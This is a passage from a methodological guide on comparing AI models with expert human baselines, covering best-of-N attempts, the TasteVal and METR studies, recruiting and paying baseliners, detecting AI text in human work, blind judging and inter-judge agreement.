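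| Number of attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 66.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 69.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 72.3 |

A model that averages 66 marks beats the typical lecturer and the better of two lecturers, but loses to the best of three. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim that a model beat the best human attempt unless they know how many human attempts there were. If the best lecturers are further ahead of the rest than a bell curve implies, the best attempt will usually be further ahead too.

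Even with only two human attempts per task, the result can depend on whether the AI is compared with the average human score or the best one. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) compared an AI agent with people at building software for business users. The agent's average score beat the average of the two people on three of the seven tasks, but beat the better of the two on only one.

The median is the middle result, and it is less sensitive than the average to one terrible attempt. If five essays get 20, 60, 62, 64 and 66 marks, the average is 54.4 and the median is 62, so a model with 58 beats the average but not the median. A model can also beat the median by a wide margin and still be far from the best. In *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), three AI agents would have ranked 9th, 10th and 11th in a data science competition with 29 teams, ahead of the median team but well below the leaders in every subject.

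Researchers should compare equal numbers of human and model attempts, such as one against one or the best of five against the best of five. Comparing a person's only attempt with the best of a model's ten favours the model. Giving people more attempts than the model is less serious if the model still wins. *PaperBench* (2025), which asked people and AI agents to reproduce machine learning research, used the best of three human attempts on each paper as its "expert" score. All eight participants had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, and they worked on the papers they felt most confident about. After a week, only the best of the three attempts continued. People overtook OpenAI's o1, whose score was an average of three runs, after about 24 hours. This shows that the best of a few well-matched specialists could beat a typical run of o1, but not that a typical specialist could.

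Picking the best attempt causes another problem when judges disagree, as they often do about essays, because the essay with the highest mark probably also had a generous reader. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 marks for the quality of the lecturers' essays and 6 for the readers' errors, which makes it 10 for the marks themselves. The highest-marked of ten essays will get about 75 on average, but only about 70 from a new reader, so using the first mark would set the standard about five marks too high. Researchers can avoid this by having one group of judges choose the best essay and another group compare it with the model's.

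### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), a test built on best attempts, examined whether AI models can plan machine learning experiments as well as human researchers. Its eight new tasks covered areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The person or model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip within 120 hours overall. Although there were many ways to approach each problem, the study needed no judges because software scored the results.

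The baseliners were 24 researchers with experience directly related to their tasks. They had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them for 4 to 16 hours of preparation, in which they read about the field and wrote a short literature review. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, three on average, and the best attempt became the baseline. Most models attempted each task six times, and their scores are averages.

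The main measure, the compute multiplier, divides the computing time the baseline needed to reach a given score by the time the model needed. If the best researcher took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. A separate measure compares final scores on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best researcher's result gets 1.

| | Compute multiplier (error range) | Final score (error range) |
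|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best researcher on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose lead is clearly more than chance. Its result is impressive because the comparison favoured people. Its average run was compared with the best of about three specialists, and it would presumably have done better against a typical one. Its lead in final scores was modest, however, and the figure of 2.30 is partly indirect. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and then converted the results using models they could compare with both Opus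 5.0 and the researchers. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed its multiplier.

The human baseline might have been higher with more practice. A monitor rejected experiment proposals that were too vague or too detailed. It rejected 5.6 proposals per run from people, but fewer than one per run from each of the leading models. People's rejection rate was 69 percent lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten, which suggests that they were still learning to use the system. Rejections used no computing time, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't see them as clear evidence that the setup held people back. A practice task would have settled whether unfamiliarity with the system lowered the baseline.

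The result supports the claim that Opus 5.5 plans this kind of experiment at least as well as the best of two or more well-qualified specialists. It does not show that the model is better than the best researchers in the field, who may not have been in the group of 24. It also does not cover choosing which problems to work on, which Jaffe and Sherburn consider an important part of research taste.

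### Who takes part, and how hard they try

People who volunteer to compete with AI may differ from their colleagues. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* invited mathematicians to sign up for a one-day event in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and said it might not accept everyone. Most participants came from the Boston area, which has relatively few specialists in analysis, one of the main branches of mathematics. An open call also tends to attract people who are curious about AI and free that day. If researchers invite people from a list instead, they can at least compare those who decline with those who accept.

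Pay affects both who takes part and how hard they work. Epoch AI offered $1,000 to the winning team, which is $200 to $250 per person, and $150 to participants who did not win a prize. That may be enough to attract a student, but it is unlikely to attract a senior professor. TasteVal paid its researchers $119 an hour, and they worked a median of 67 hours. Including pay, each human run cost an average of $9,123, about 32 times as much as an Opus 5.5 run, which cost $282.

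A sensible approach is to pay professionals their usual rate, plus a bonus for work that the judges score highly. A flat fee gives people a reason to finish quickly, as some of the MFA-trained writers may have done. Researchers should also record each person's hours and ask afterwards, in confidence, whether they would have been willing to publish the work.

Refusals can distort a baseline more than low effort does. Only one of the 124 people at Burgman and colleagues' workshops refused to let the researchers use their answers, but all of them had already agreed to attend. A famous novelist has much more to lose from a published defeat by a machine, and those who expect to lose may be the most likely to refuse. Or the busiest and most successful may refuse, which would make the baseline too weak. Suppose researchers invite 20 leading novelists, six accept, and the model wins 60 percent of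 its comparisons with those six. If it would have won only 30 percent against the other 14, its win rate against all 20 would be (6 × 60 + 14 × 30) / 20 = 39 percent, so the model would appear to beat the invited novelists only because 14 of them refused.

Researchers can reduce refusals by promising not to publish individual results, and by letting people submit unpublished work they have already written, as Vauhini Vara did. They should report how many people they invited, how many accepted and how many dropped out. If someone refuses, they should choose a replacement from the same list by the same rule.

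### Three tiers of baseliner

The best way to avoid arguments about who counts as an expert is to recruit three groups and report the model's result against each separately. The rules below are examples that a project could adapt.

| Tier | Philosophy | Fiction | How to recruit | What a model that matches them can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | People who finished a PhD in the past three years | Recent MFA graduates | Random draw from the graduates of several programmes | As good as people with advanced training |
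| Practising | Authors in 15 named journals in the past five years | Novelists with a book from an established publisher in the past five years | Random draw from a full list | As good as working professionals |
| Leading | People whom a large share of the practising group name as the best on the topic | People shortlisted for named prizes in the past ten years | Invite everyone who meets the rule | As good as the leaders who took part |

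Some people will qualify for more than one tier, and researchers should place them in the highest. Despite the results on reputation, nominations are a suitable way to choose the leading philosophers, because the claim at that tier is about the people whom other philosophers most admire. The study can test whether they also write the best essays.

If a small project can afford only one tier, for most claims it should be the practising one, because "as good as an expert" usually means as good as someone who does the work for a living. Adding the trained tier is relatively cheap and makes the result much easier to interpret. If judges prefer the practising philosophers' essays to the recent graduates', the test can detect a difference in expertise, and a tie between the model and the practising group is some evidence that the model's essays are as good as theirs. If judges show no preference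 between the two groups, a tie with the model may only mean that the task was too easy or the judges too inconsistent to reveal a difference.

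## Getting human and machine work under fair conditions

Once researchers have chosen their baseliners, they need work to compare with the model's. They can commission new pieces or use pieces the experts have already published.

### Published work or commissioned work

Published work usually shows experts at their best. A philosopher may spend a year on an article, discuss it with colleagues, and revise it after referees find its weak points. Few projects could pay 30 experts to work this way.

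A published article may be in the model's training data, and a specialist judge may recognise it, which would unblind the comparison. Referees and editors have also improved it. Their help is fair if the claim is about published philosophy, but testing how well philosophers write on their own requires drafts that nobody else has worked on.

When the human baseline is a published article, its author chose the question, and researchers have to write a brief for the model afterwards. A brief that asks only for "an essay on promises made under threat" may lead the model to answer a different question from the article's, while one that summarises the article's argument gives the model the hardest part of the work.

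Recent articles may not be written entirely by humans either. Linacre (2026) reports in *Philosophically speaking* that in August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by AI, to start a debate about scholarship. The journal acknowledged the AI's role, but other authors may use AI without saying so.

Commissioned work avoids most of these problems, because the human writers and the model get the same brief, and neither the model nor the judges can have seen the finished work before. Its weakness is that writers have less reason to contribute their best work. A philosopher with an original argument would rather send it to a journal than use it in someone's experiment. Researchers can reduce this problem by letting writers keep the copyright and publish the essay later.

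For most claims, commissioning essays is better than using published work, with a small check comparing the two. Researchers could take a self-contained passage from one older article by each of ten baseliners and have judges compare it with the same person's commissioned essay. If the published passages win nearly every time, the commissioned essays understate what these people can do.

### Equal conditions, or each side at its best

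A fair comparison can give both sides the same conditions, or give each side the conditions that help it most. The first design supports a claim such as "given this brief and one day, the model writes a better essay than a working philosopher". The second supports the claim that the best AI essays are as good as these philosophers' best. The table shows how the two designs would handle each condition.

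| Condition | Equal conditions | Each side at its best |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Identical wording | Same question, but each side chooses its angle |
| Length | Same range | Same range, long enough to develop an idea |
| Time | Same limit | Weeks for the expert, and as long as the model keeps improving |
| Research tools | Same library and search access | Whatever each side works best with, except AI for the expert |
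| Revision | Same number of rounds | Unlimited |
| Editorial help | None | The same editor comments on both sides' drafts |
| Pay and computing budget | Same cost per essay | A professional fee with a bonus, and computing until more stops helping |
| Model prompt | The brief alone | A prompt developed on other topics, then fixed |
| Number of outputs | One each | Several each, in equal numbers |
| Who selects | Nobody | The expert picks one essay, and the model picks one of its own |

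The same conditions can affect humans and models differently. A two-hour limit is tight for a philosopher but barely restricts a model that finishes in minutes. A study that gives both sides two hours compares only the work they can produce in that time, which matters to a newspaper with a deadline but much less to a journal.

As with the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, the model's set-up can change the result. Poy (2026), in *A small experiment in academic writing*, asked two AI systems for a 1,500-word text on how historians have written about Argentine labour before 1930, a subject he knows well. One was among Google's cheapest models, and it answered a one-sentence prompt within two seconds. Its text cited no sources, named one historian and described a turn towards microhistory that never happened. The other was Claude Opus 5.5 working as an agent, with instructions to research the subject first.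 It worked for about 25 minutes, collected 22 documents and recorded the passage behind each claim.

Poy changed the model, the prompt and the tools at once, and gave the second system several sources it could not reach on its own, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Still, anyone who concluded from the first system alone that AI can't write history would have based that conclusion on a cheap model that worked for two seconds.

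Researchers can fairly develop a prompt as long as they do it on practice topics. If they keep adjusting it until the model does well on the actual question, they have used information that no baseliner had. If the model writes several drafts, it should choose which one to submit, just as a human writer does.

Many studies fall between the two designs, comparing a carefully tuned model with people who had one afternoon. If the model wins under those conditions, the result supports neither claim, but a loss would be informative because the conditions favoured the model. Researchers who can't make conditions fair should therefore work out which side the conditions favour, and trust the result more if that side loses.

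### What a short length limit removes

Dennett's brief answers and the 450-word limit in the largest fiction study made judging practical, but a short limit can remove the part of the work where experts excel.

Short answers don't show judges whether a philosopher or a model can test a principle and revise it. Suppose the question is whether a promise made under threat is binding. In 100 words, either can say that it isn't, because a threatened person has not freely agreed to anything. In 2,000 words, the philosopher might notice that the same reasoning would release a defeated country from a peace treaty it signed under threat. They might then look for a difference between the two cases, fail to find one, and revise the original principle.

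Suppose experts and a model both average 7 out of 10 for stating a position, but the experts average 8 for dealing with objections and the model averages 5. On short answers, which have no room for objections, they tie. On long essays, the experts win by 7.5 to 6 if judges weigh both skills equally. If the model handled objections better than the experts, its advantage would not show in short answers.

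Fiction has a similar problem, because an ending that depends on something the reader half noticed 3,000 words earlier needs the 3,000 words.

If money allows, researchers should ask the same experts for a short piece and a long one. If a model wins 50 percent of comparisons at 300 words but 30 percent at 3,000, researchers should claim only that it can match the experts at writing a paragraph.

### METR's baselines for software and research

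METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has paid professionals for thousands of hours of work on the tasks it gives to models. Software scores the results, so METR does not need judges, but it has run into most of the other problems of getting good work from people.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, to measure how long tasks take. They then calculated each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The people who did the longer tasks had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

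In HCAST, a METR collection of longer tasks, people tried to reach a target score and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. In RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning research tasks, people had eight hours to get the best score they could, and their average became the score a model had to reach.

Under the HCAST payment scheme, people stuck on a hard task could often earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to an easier one. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for these people, it came to about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid them to spend up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, and if they are right, the badly designed payments made skilled professionals look far less capable than they were.

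*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the human results anyway, because if people often fail at long tasks too, demanding a fixed success rate from a model holds it to a standard that people don't meet. Whether using those results is fair depends on why the people failed. Failures caused by difficulty belong in the baseline, but failures caused by boredom are weak evidence about ability, and it isn't always possible to tell the two apart from METR's records.

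METR's original method averages only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If two people finish a task in three hours and a third gives up after seven, it counts as a three-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by LessWrong member ErnestScribbler (November 2026), recalculated the horizons with failed attempts included, and they rose by 28 to 47 percent. Differences between the people who attempted the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of exactly how they compare with people, which is what an expert baseline is meant to measure.

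Familiarity with the task made an even larger difference. METR asked outside contractors to fix problems in its software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that still needed changes. The models performed about as the contractors' times would predict. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, since someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

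The contractors also had to get used to the tests. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Much of the original test has since become too easy for models. METR's current public page uses a larger set of tasks, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even that set as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that there are few long tasks and that their human times are guessed, rather than measured, more often than those of shorter tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

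The time a task takes people may also be an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30 minutes, but rose steadily for longer tasks.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

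### What carries over to essays and fiction

RE-Bench's approach suits open-ended work better, because an essay has no target score at which its author can stop. Researchers should set a generous time limit and ask for the best work possible within it. A bonus for speed made sense when METR wanted to time people, but here it would encourage hurried essays, which researchers need to avoid in a baseline.

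Leaving out failures in METR's data made tasks seem shorter, so models looked worse at long tasks than they were. With essays, leaving out the weak ones makes the human standard too high. Suppose eight philosophers' essays average 68 marks and two others get 40 each. A model that scores 65 beats the average of all ten, which is 62.4, but falls below the average if researchers drop the two weak essays. Researchers should exclude an essay only for reasons unrelated to ability, such as illness, and report every exclusion.

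A philosopher of language assigned to write about promises is in much the same position as METR's contractors. Researchers can publish a list of ten questions, let each baseliner choose one, and give the model the chosen questions. They can also announce the questions weeks in advance to give people time to read, and pay for a practice piece to clear up any confusion about the instructions.

No time limit is obviously right, but researchers can check whether theirs was too short by saving a copy of each essay after three hours, two days and two weeks. Judges then compare the versions without knowing which is which. If they find the two-week version much better than the two-day version, the writers were probably still improving at the deadline, and the baseline understates what they can do.

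### How much human writing contains AI

If a human baseline contains AI text, comparing a model with it partly means comparing the model with other models. Paying people and forbidding AI does not reliably prevent this. METR recorded its HCAST baseliners' screens and sound but still had to discard some attempts because people had used disallowed AI tools.

The clearest figures on people ignoring a ban come from university admissions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a detector on almost 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants had signed a statement that they had not used AI. In 2025, the detector classed at least one essay from 56 percent of applicants as written mainly by AI, compared with practically none before ChatGPT appeared. Established writers may behave better than these applicants,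 many of whom were working in a second language. But commissioning essays online also rewards people for good text when nobody is watching.

Recent PhDs are an obvious group to recruit as trained baseliners, but some of them use AI too. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) reports an analysis of American philosophy dissertation abstracts. The share with at least 2 percent AI text rose from 1.3 percent in 2024 to 7.8 percent in 2025 and 11.1 percent so far in 2026.

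Noichl's November 2026 estimate of around 12 percent for published philosophy is based on nearly 12,000 papers from 2021 onwards. He took them from two respected open-access journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and two large archives where philosophers post papers. He ran them through MELD, a free detector, after setting its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the papers from 2021 and 2022, which were almost certainly written by humans.

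The 12 percent is the share of text above that threshold, so it could come from a few papers written entirely by AI or from many with a few AI paragraphs. Noichl counted any text that had passed through a model, including human sentences that a model had polished. About one of the 12 percentage points could be false alarms. He also suspects that MELD is worse than the best commercial detector at recognising text from the newest models, which would make the figure too low. Only about a third of the largest archive's 2026 records were available. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) points out that the figure would also change with a different detector or threshold.

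*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) used a different method and produced a far higher number. It looked for unusual rises in words that models tend to overuse, and estimated that 89 percent of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of AI by the end of 2025. However, it covers a different field, and its method detects much lighter AI use.

Even if only 12 percent of recent philosophy papers contained AI text, which is Noichl's lower figure, a baseline of 30 randomly sampled papers would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one with AI text (1 − 0.88^30).

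### Keeping AI out

Detectors are the cheapest defence, and they have become good at spotting unedited AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four of them on 1,992 passages from six genres, including novels, news and restaurant reviews. One detector, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text, or AI text for human text, on medium and long passages. It also remained accurate when the researchers ran AI text through a "humanizer", software that rewrites AI text to avoid detection.

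Later tests confirm that detectors rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages that the researchers took to be human-written. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors are much easier to evade than the 2025 results suggested. The researchers started with 306 academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015, had a model rework or replace them, and then ran the output through a different humanizer.

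| Text | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original human abstracts | 0% | 0% |
| Abstracts that AI had reworded | 64% | 38% |
| New abstracts that AI wrote from the article | 97% | 84% |
| AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

If 12 of 60 baseliners secretly use AI, eight might submit the model's text unchanged and four might disguise it first. At Pangram's detection rates, researchers would probably catch all eight and none of the four, leaving 4 AI essays among the remaining 52. Detectors also miss undisguised text from some models. In the fiction study, Pangram missed nearly all the excerpts from fine-tuned models.

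No detector can tell when someone has put an AI's idea into their own words. A philosopher could ask a model for the best objection to an argument, write it up without help, and pass every detection test. This is probably the most serious gap in detection when a baseline is meant to measure original thinking.

Supervision prevents baseliners from using AI while they write. They work in a monitored room, or on a computer that has no AI tools and records the screen, and researchers provide the books and articles they ask for. This method suits an essay that takes a day but not a novella, which some good writers would refuse to write under these conditions.

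For longer projects, researchers can ask for the full draft history, which shows whether an argument developed through false starts or was pasted in whole. A determined cheat can retype a model's text slowly, so it also helps to interview the author about the essay. Karr and colleagues recommend reviewing drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation alongside any detector score, though they did not measure how often such reviews are wrong.

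Work written before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022 is very unlikely to contain AI-generated text. But if it was published, the model may have trained on it and judges may recognize it. Unpublished work from before the release avoids both problems, and many philosophers and novelists have some. They may have left it unpublished because it wasn't good enough, so researchers should ask why it wasn't published and whether it was ever rejected.

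For a commissioned essay, a sensible approach is to supervise one day of writing, then allow a few weeks of revision with a full draft history. Researchers can run an AI detector on the final essays and interview anyone whose essay it flags. They should also promise full payment to writers who admit using AI, since those who would lose their fee may hide it.

### The expert with AI as a second baseline

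Many experts now use AI in their ordinary work, and an employer may care more about what they produce with it than without it. A second baseline, in which the same experts are allowed to use a named model, would measure this. RE-Bench's baseliners had access to AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores, so the results are hard to read as a measure of people working alone.

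Researchers can tell whether the expert still contributes anything by comparing the scores of experts alone, the model alone and the two together. Suppose philosophers working alone average 62 marks, the model alone averages 66 and the two together average 71. The model writes better essays than the philosophers, but working with a philosopher raises its average by 5 marks. If the two together also averaged 66, an editor who only wanted good essays could leave the philosopher out.

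The second baseline needs updating whenever the tools change. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to speed up a piece of software. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The description "experts with AI" is therefore too vague unless it names the model.

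Offering an AI-assisted condition may also help recruit people for the unaided one. In an earlier METR study of software developers, some refused to take part or held back certain work because they expected AI to speed it up. A baseline that bans AI could lose the writers who rely on it most. Researchers can ask every baseliner to write one essay with AI and one without, and randomize the order and which question is answered with AI.

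## Judging the work blind

Researchers can ask judges whether a machine wrote an essay, whether it is better than another essay, and how good it is. The answers can differ, since judges may mistake a dull machine-written essay for a person's or recognize an excellent one as a machine's. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's comparison of models with professionals, xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, which revealed the source of a document but did not make the rest of it worse. Judges can also prefer a model's essay to an expert's when neither deserves publication, and only a grade against a fixed standard would show that.

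A claim about quality therefore needs preferences or grades. Identification tests are most useful for checking whether the judges were really blind.

### Putting identification tests on one scale

The experts on Dennett picked his answer out of five options 51 percent of the time, well above the 20 percent expected from guessing. Members of the public scored 50 percent on GPT-3's recipes and news articles, but they had only two options, so they did no better than chance.

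A measure called d′ ("d-prime") makes the two formats comparable. It assumes that each answer gives a judge an impression of how much it sounds like Dennett. For machine answers, these impressions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and for Dennett's answers, a curve of the same width with a mean of d′. If d′ is 0, judges can only guess. Judges pick the answer that sounds most like Dennett to them, so they are right when his answer sounds more like him than all four machine answers do.

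If his answer makes an impression of strength x, the chance that one machine answer falls below it is Φ(x), the share of the standard bell curve below x. The chance that all four do is Φ(x)⁴. Averaging over every value x could take gives the judges' accuracy:

accuracy = ∫ Φ(x)⁴ φ(x − d′) dx

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. No simple formula gives d′ from the accuracy, but you can find it by trying different values in a spreadsheet. A d′ of 0.8 gives 43 percent, 1.05 gives 51 percent and 1.3 gives 59 percent, so the experts' d′ was about 1.05.

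In a choice between two answers, Dennett's has to beat only one. The difference between two impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so:

accuracy = Φ(d′ / √2) = Φ(1.05 / 1.41) = Φ(0.74) = 0.77

With two options, the experts would have been right about 77 percent of the time, and their error range of 42 to 60 percent would become roughly 71 to 83 percent.

Some studies show judges one text at a time. d′ then depends on two rates: how often judges correctly label a machine text as machine-written, and how often they wrongly label a human text as machine-written. Converting each rate to its position on the bell curve and subtracting the second from the first gives d′. The last two rows of the table come from such a study.

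| Judges | Task | Result | d′ | Accuracy with two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett experts | Pick one of five | 51% right | 1.05 | 77% |
| Blog readers | Pick one of five | 48% right | 0.96 | 75% |
| Paid participants | Pick one of five | 24% right | 0.16 | 55% |
| Frequent AI users | Label one article | 93% of AI articles caught, 3% of human ones wrongly flagged | 3.3 | 99% |
| People who don't write with AI | Label one article | 57% caught, 52% wrongly flagged | 0.1 | 53% |

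The figures are approximate, because each row pools several people and texts of varying difficulty. The conversion also corrects only for the format, not for the difference between telling Dennett from an imitation and telling a journalist from a chatbot.

### Readers who recognise AI text

The articles in the last two rows come from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The study paired short nonfiction articles from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American* with articles a model wrote under the same titles and subtitles. Nine freelancers then labelled articles as human or AI and explained each decision.

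Four of the nine never used AI, or never used it for writing. They did little better than chance, yet rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average. The other five, who often used AI for writing, were excellent. They went on to judge 300 articles, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or generated with prompts meant to evade detection, and their majority vote was wrong about one.

Individuals were less reliable than the group. One of the five caught at least 87 percent of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17 percent of those by OpenAI's o1-Pro, and none when o1-Pro had instructions to disguise its style. This person had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. All the models tested are now old, so the same readers might do better or worse with current ones.

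The five often noticed words that AI favours, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says" while models vary it with "notes" and "explains". A reader can spot all of this without knowing anything about the article's subject. In the short-story experiments, too, readers who knew about AI guessed better, but knowing about fiction did not help. A philosopher who drafts with AI every day may therefore recognise a model's essay within a paragraph, even if researchers carefully remove the names.

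### Hiding the source

Recognition matters because a label alone can change a rating, as it did for identical stories in the *Bot or not* experiments.

Researchers can hide the source as follows.

1. Put every essay in the same font, layout and file format, and make quotation marks, dashes, headings and references uniform.
2. Remove whatever names the source or plainly reveals it, such as "as I argued in my 2019 book" or a chatbot's offer to expand on any point. Change as few words as possible, follow the same written rules for both sides, and keep a log.
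3. Leave the style alone. Replacing "crucial" or repairing a clumsy sentence changes the work that the judges have to assess.
4. Shuffle the order for each judge. In paired comparisons, put the model's essay first half the time.
5. Collect every preference and grade before mentioning that anyone will have to guess the source. Judges who expect to guess will read for clues.
6. Ask for the guesses, allow "don't know", and ask what prompted each one.

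OpenAI's team left the style alone but only partly followed the first two steps. They removed model names from file names but did not edit the contents, so judges may have noticed the long dashes in OpenAI's work and the first-person phrasing in Claude's. Making the dashes uniform and deleting Grok's mentions of itself would have done no harm. Claude's phrasing is harder to remove because that would mean rewriting sentences.

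### Checking whether the judges could tell

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients guess whether they are taking the drug or the placebo. The researchers often measure this with Bang's blinding index, which is the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of answers, including "don't know". The index is 0 when people guess at random and 1 when they are always right. Here are invented guesses about 80 essays.

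| | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 AI essays | 24 | 8 | 8 | (24 − 8) / 40 = 0.40 |
| 40 human essays | 14 | 18 | 8 | (18 − 14) / 40 = 0.10 |

A common rule of thumb treats a blinding index above 0.2 as a sign that blinding failed, so these judges could often recognise the AI essays. Each kind of essay needs its own index, because averaging the two can hide a pattern in the guesses. A judge who called all 80 essays human would score 1 on the human essays and −1 on the AI ones, for an average of 0.

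A high index doesn't prove that something leaked, though, because judges may guess "AI" when an essay is bad, just as the poetry readers guessed "human" for poems they liked. The reasons judges give for their guesses help separate the two cases. "It says 'vibrant' twice" suggests that the style revealed the source, while "the reply to the objection misses the point" is a judgment of quality, which blinding isn't meant to prevent.

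For the same reason, researchers shouldn't throw out the judges who guessed correctly. Those judges may have been the ones who noticed the weak arguments. It is better to measure how much suspicion of AI could have changed the marks. Researchers can give the same essays to new judges from the same profession, label each essay "by a philosopher" or "by an AI" at random, and tell the judges afterwards that the labels were random. Suppose the AI label lowers an essay's score by 5 marks out of 100. In the table, judges suspected AI in 60 percent of the AI essays and 35 percent of the human ones. If suspicion has the same effect as the label, it lowered the AI essays' scores by 3 marks on average and the human essays' by 1.75, a difference of 1.25. Prejudice could then explain all of a 1-mark human lead, but only part of an 8-mark one.

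If judges dislike AI and recognise the model's essays but still prefer them, the result is stronger because their bias worked against the model. Projects that need better blinding can look for subject experts who rarely use AI, although there are fewer of them every year.

### Paired choices, grades and checklists

When judges choose between two essays, it doesn't matter if some judges are stricter than others, because each applies their own standard to both essays. But the choice doesn't show how good either essay is. Paired comparison is also slow. In *GDPval*, each comparison took judges more than an hour.

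A single overall grade shows whether an essay is any good, and lets judges credit strengths nobody anticipated. But a 65 from a strict judge may be higher praise than a 70 from a generous one. If researchers use grades, every judge should mark both human and AI essays, so that strictness affects both equally.

Checklists and scoring guides, or rubrics, break quality into parts, which makes disagreements easier to understand and usually reduces them. In the *EuroExec* test of business questions, markers agreed more on the checklist than on general scores. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), which uses rubrics to train models to write, describes what can go wrong in making them. Vague criteria such as "clarity" leave each judge to decide what they mean. A requirement that the rubric leaves out earns no credit, and overlapping criteria count the same quality twice. If a rubric gives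 10 points each to "originality", "fresh ideas" and "clarity", originality is worth two-thirds of the total, which is probably unintended.

Their remedy is to describe what each level looks like. For an argument, a judge could check whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether the author explains how. But even a careful rubric can penalise a brilliant essay that rejects the question, and a model may be especially good at supplying everything the rubric lists.

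For essays and fiction, the main result should be which piece in each pair the judges choose. Judges should also give each piece an overall grade, as a check on the standard of the work. They can fill in a short rubric last, to explain their choice without being influenced by the rubric when they make it.

### When judges disagree

Raw agreement between judges can be misleading, because two people who decide by tossing coins will agree about half the time. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. In the invented example below, two judges compare the same 100 pairs of essays.

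| | Judge B prefers the AI essay | Judge B prefers the human essay |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A prefers the AI essay | 40 | 15 |
| Judge A prefers the human essay | 15 | 30 |

They agree on 70 pairs. Each of them prefers the AI essay 55 percent of the time, so by chance they would agree on 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 50.5 percent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

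kappa = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39

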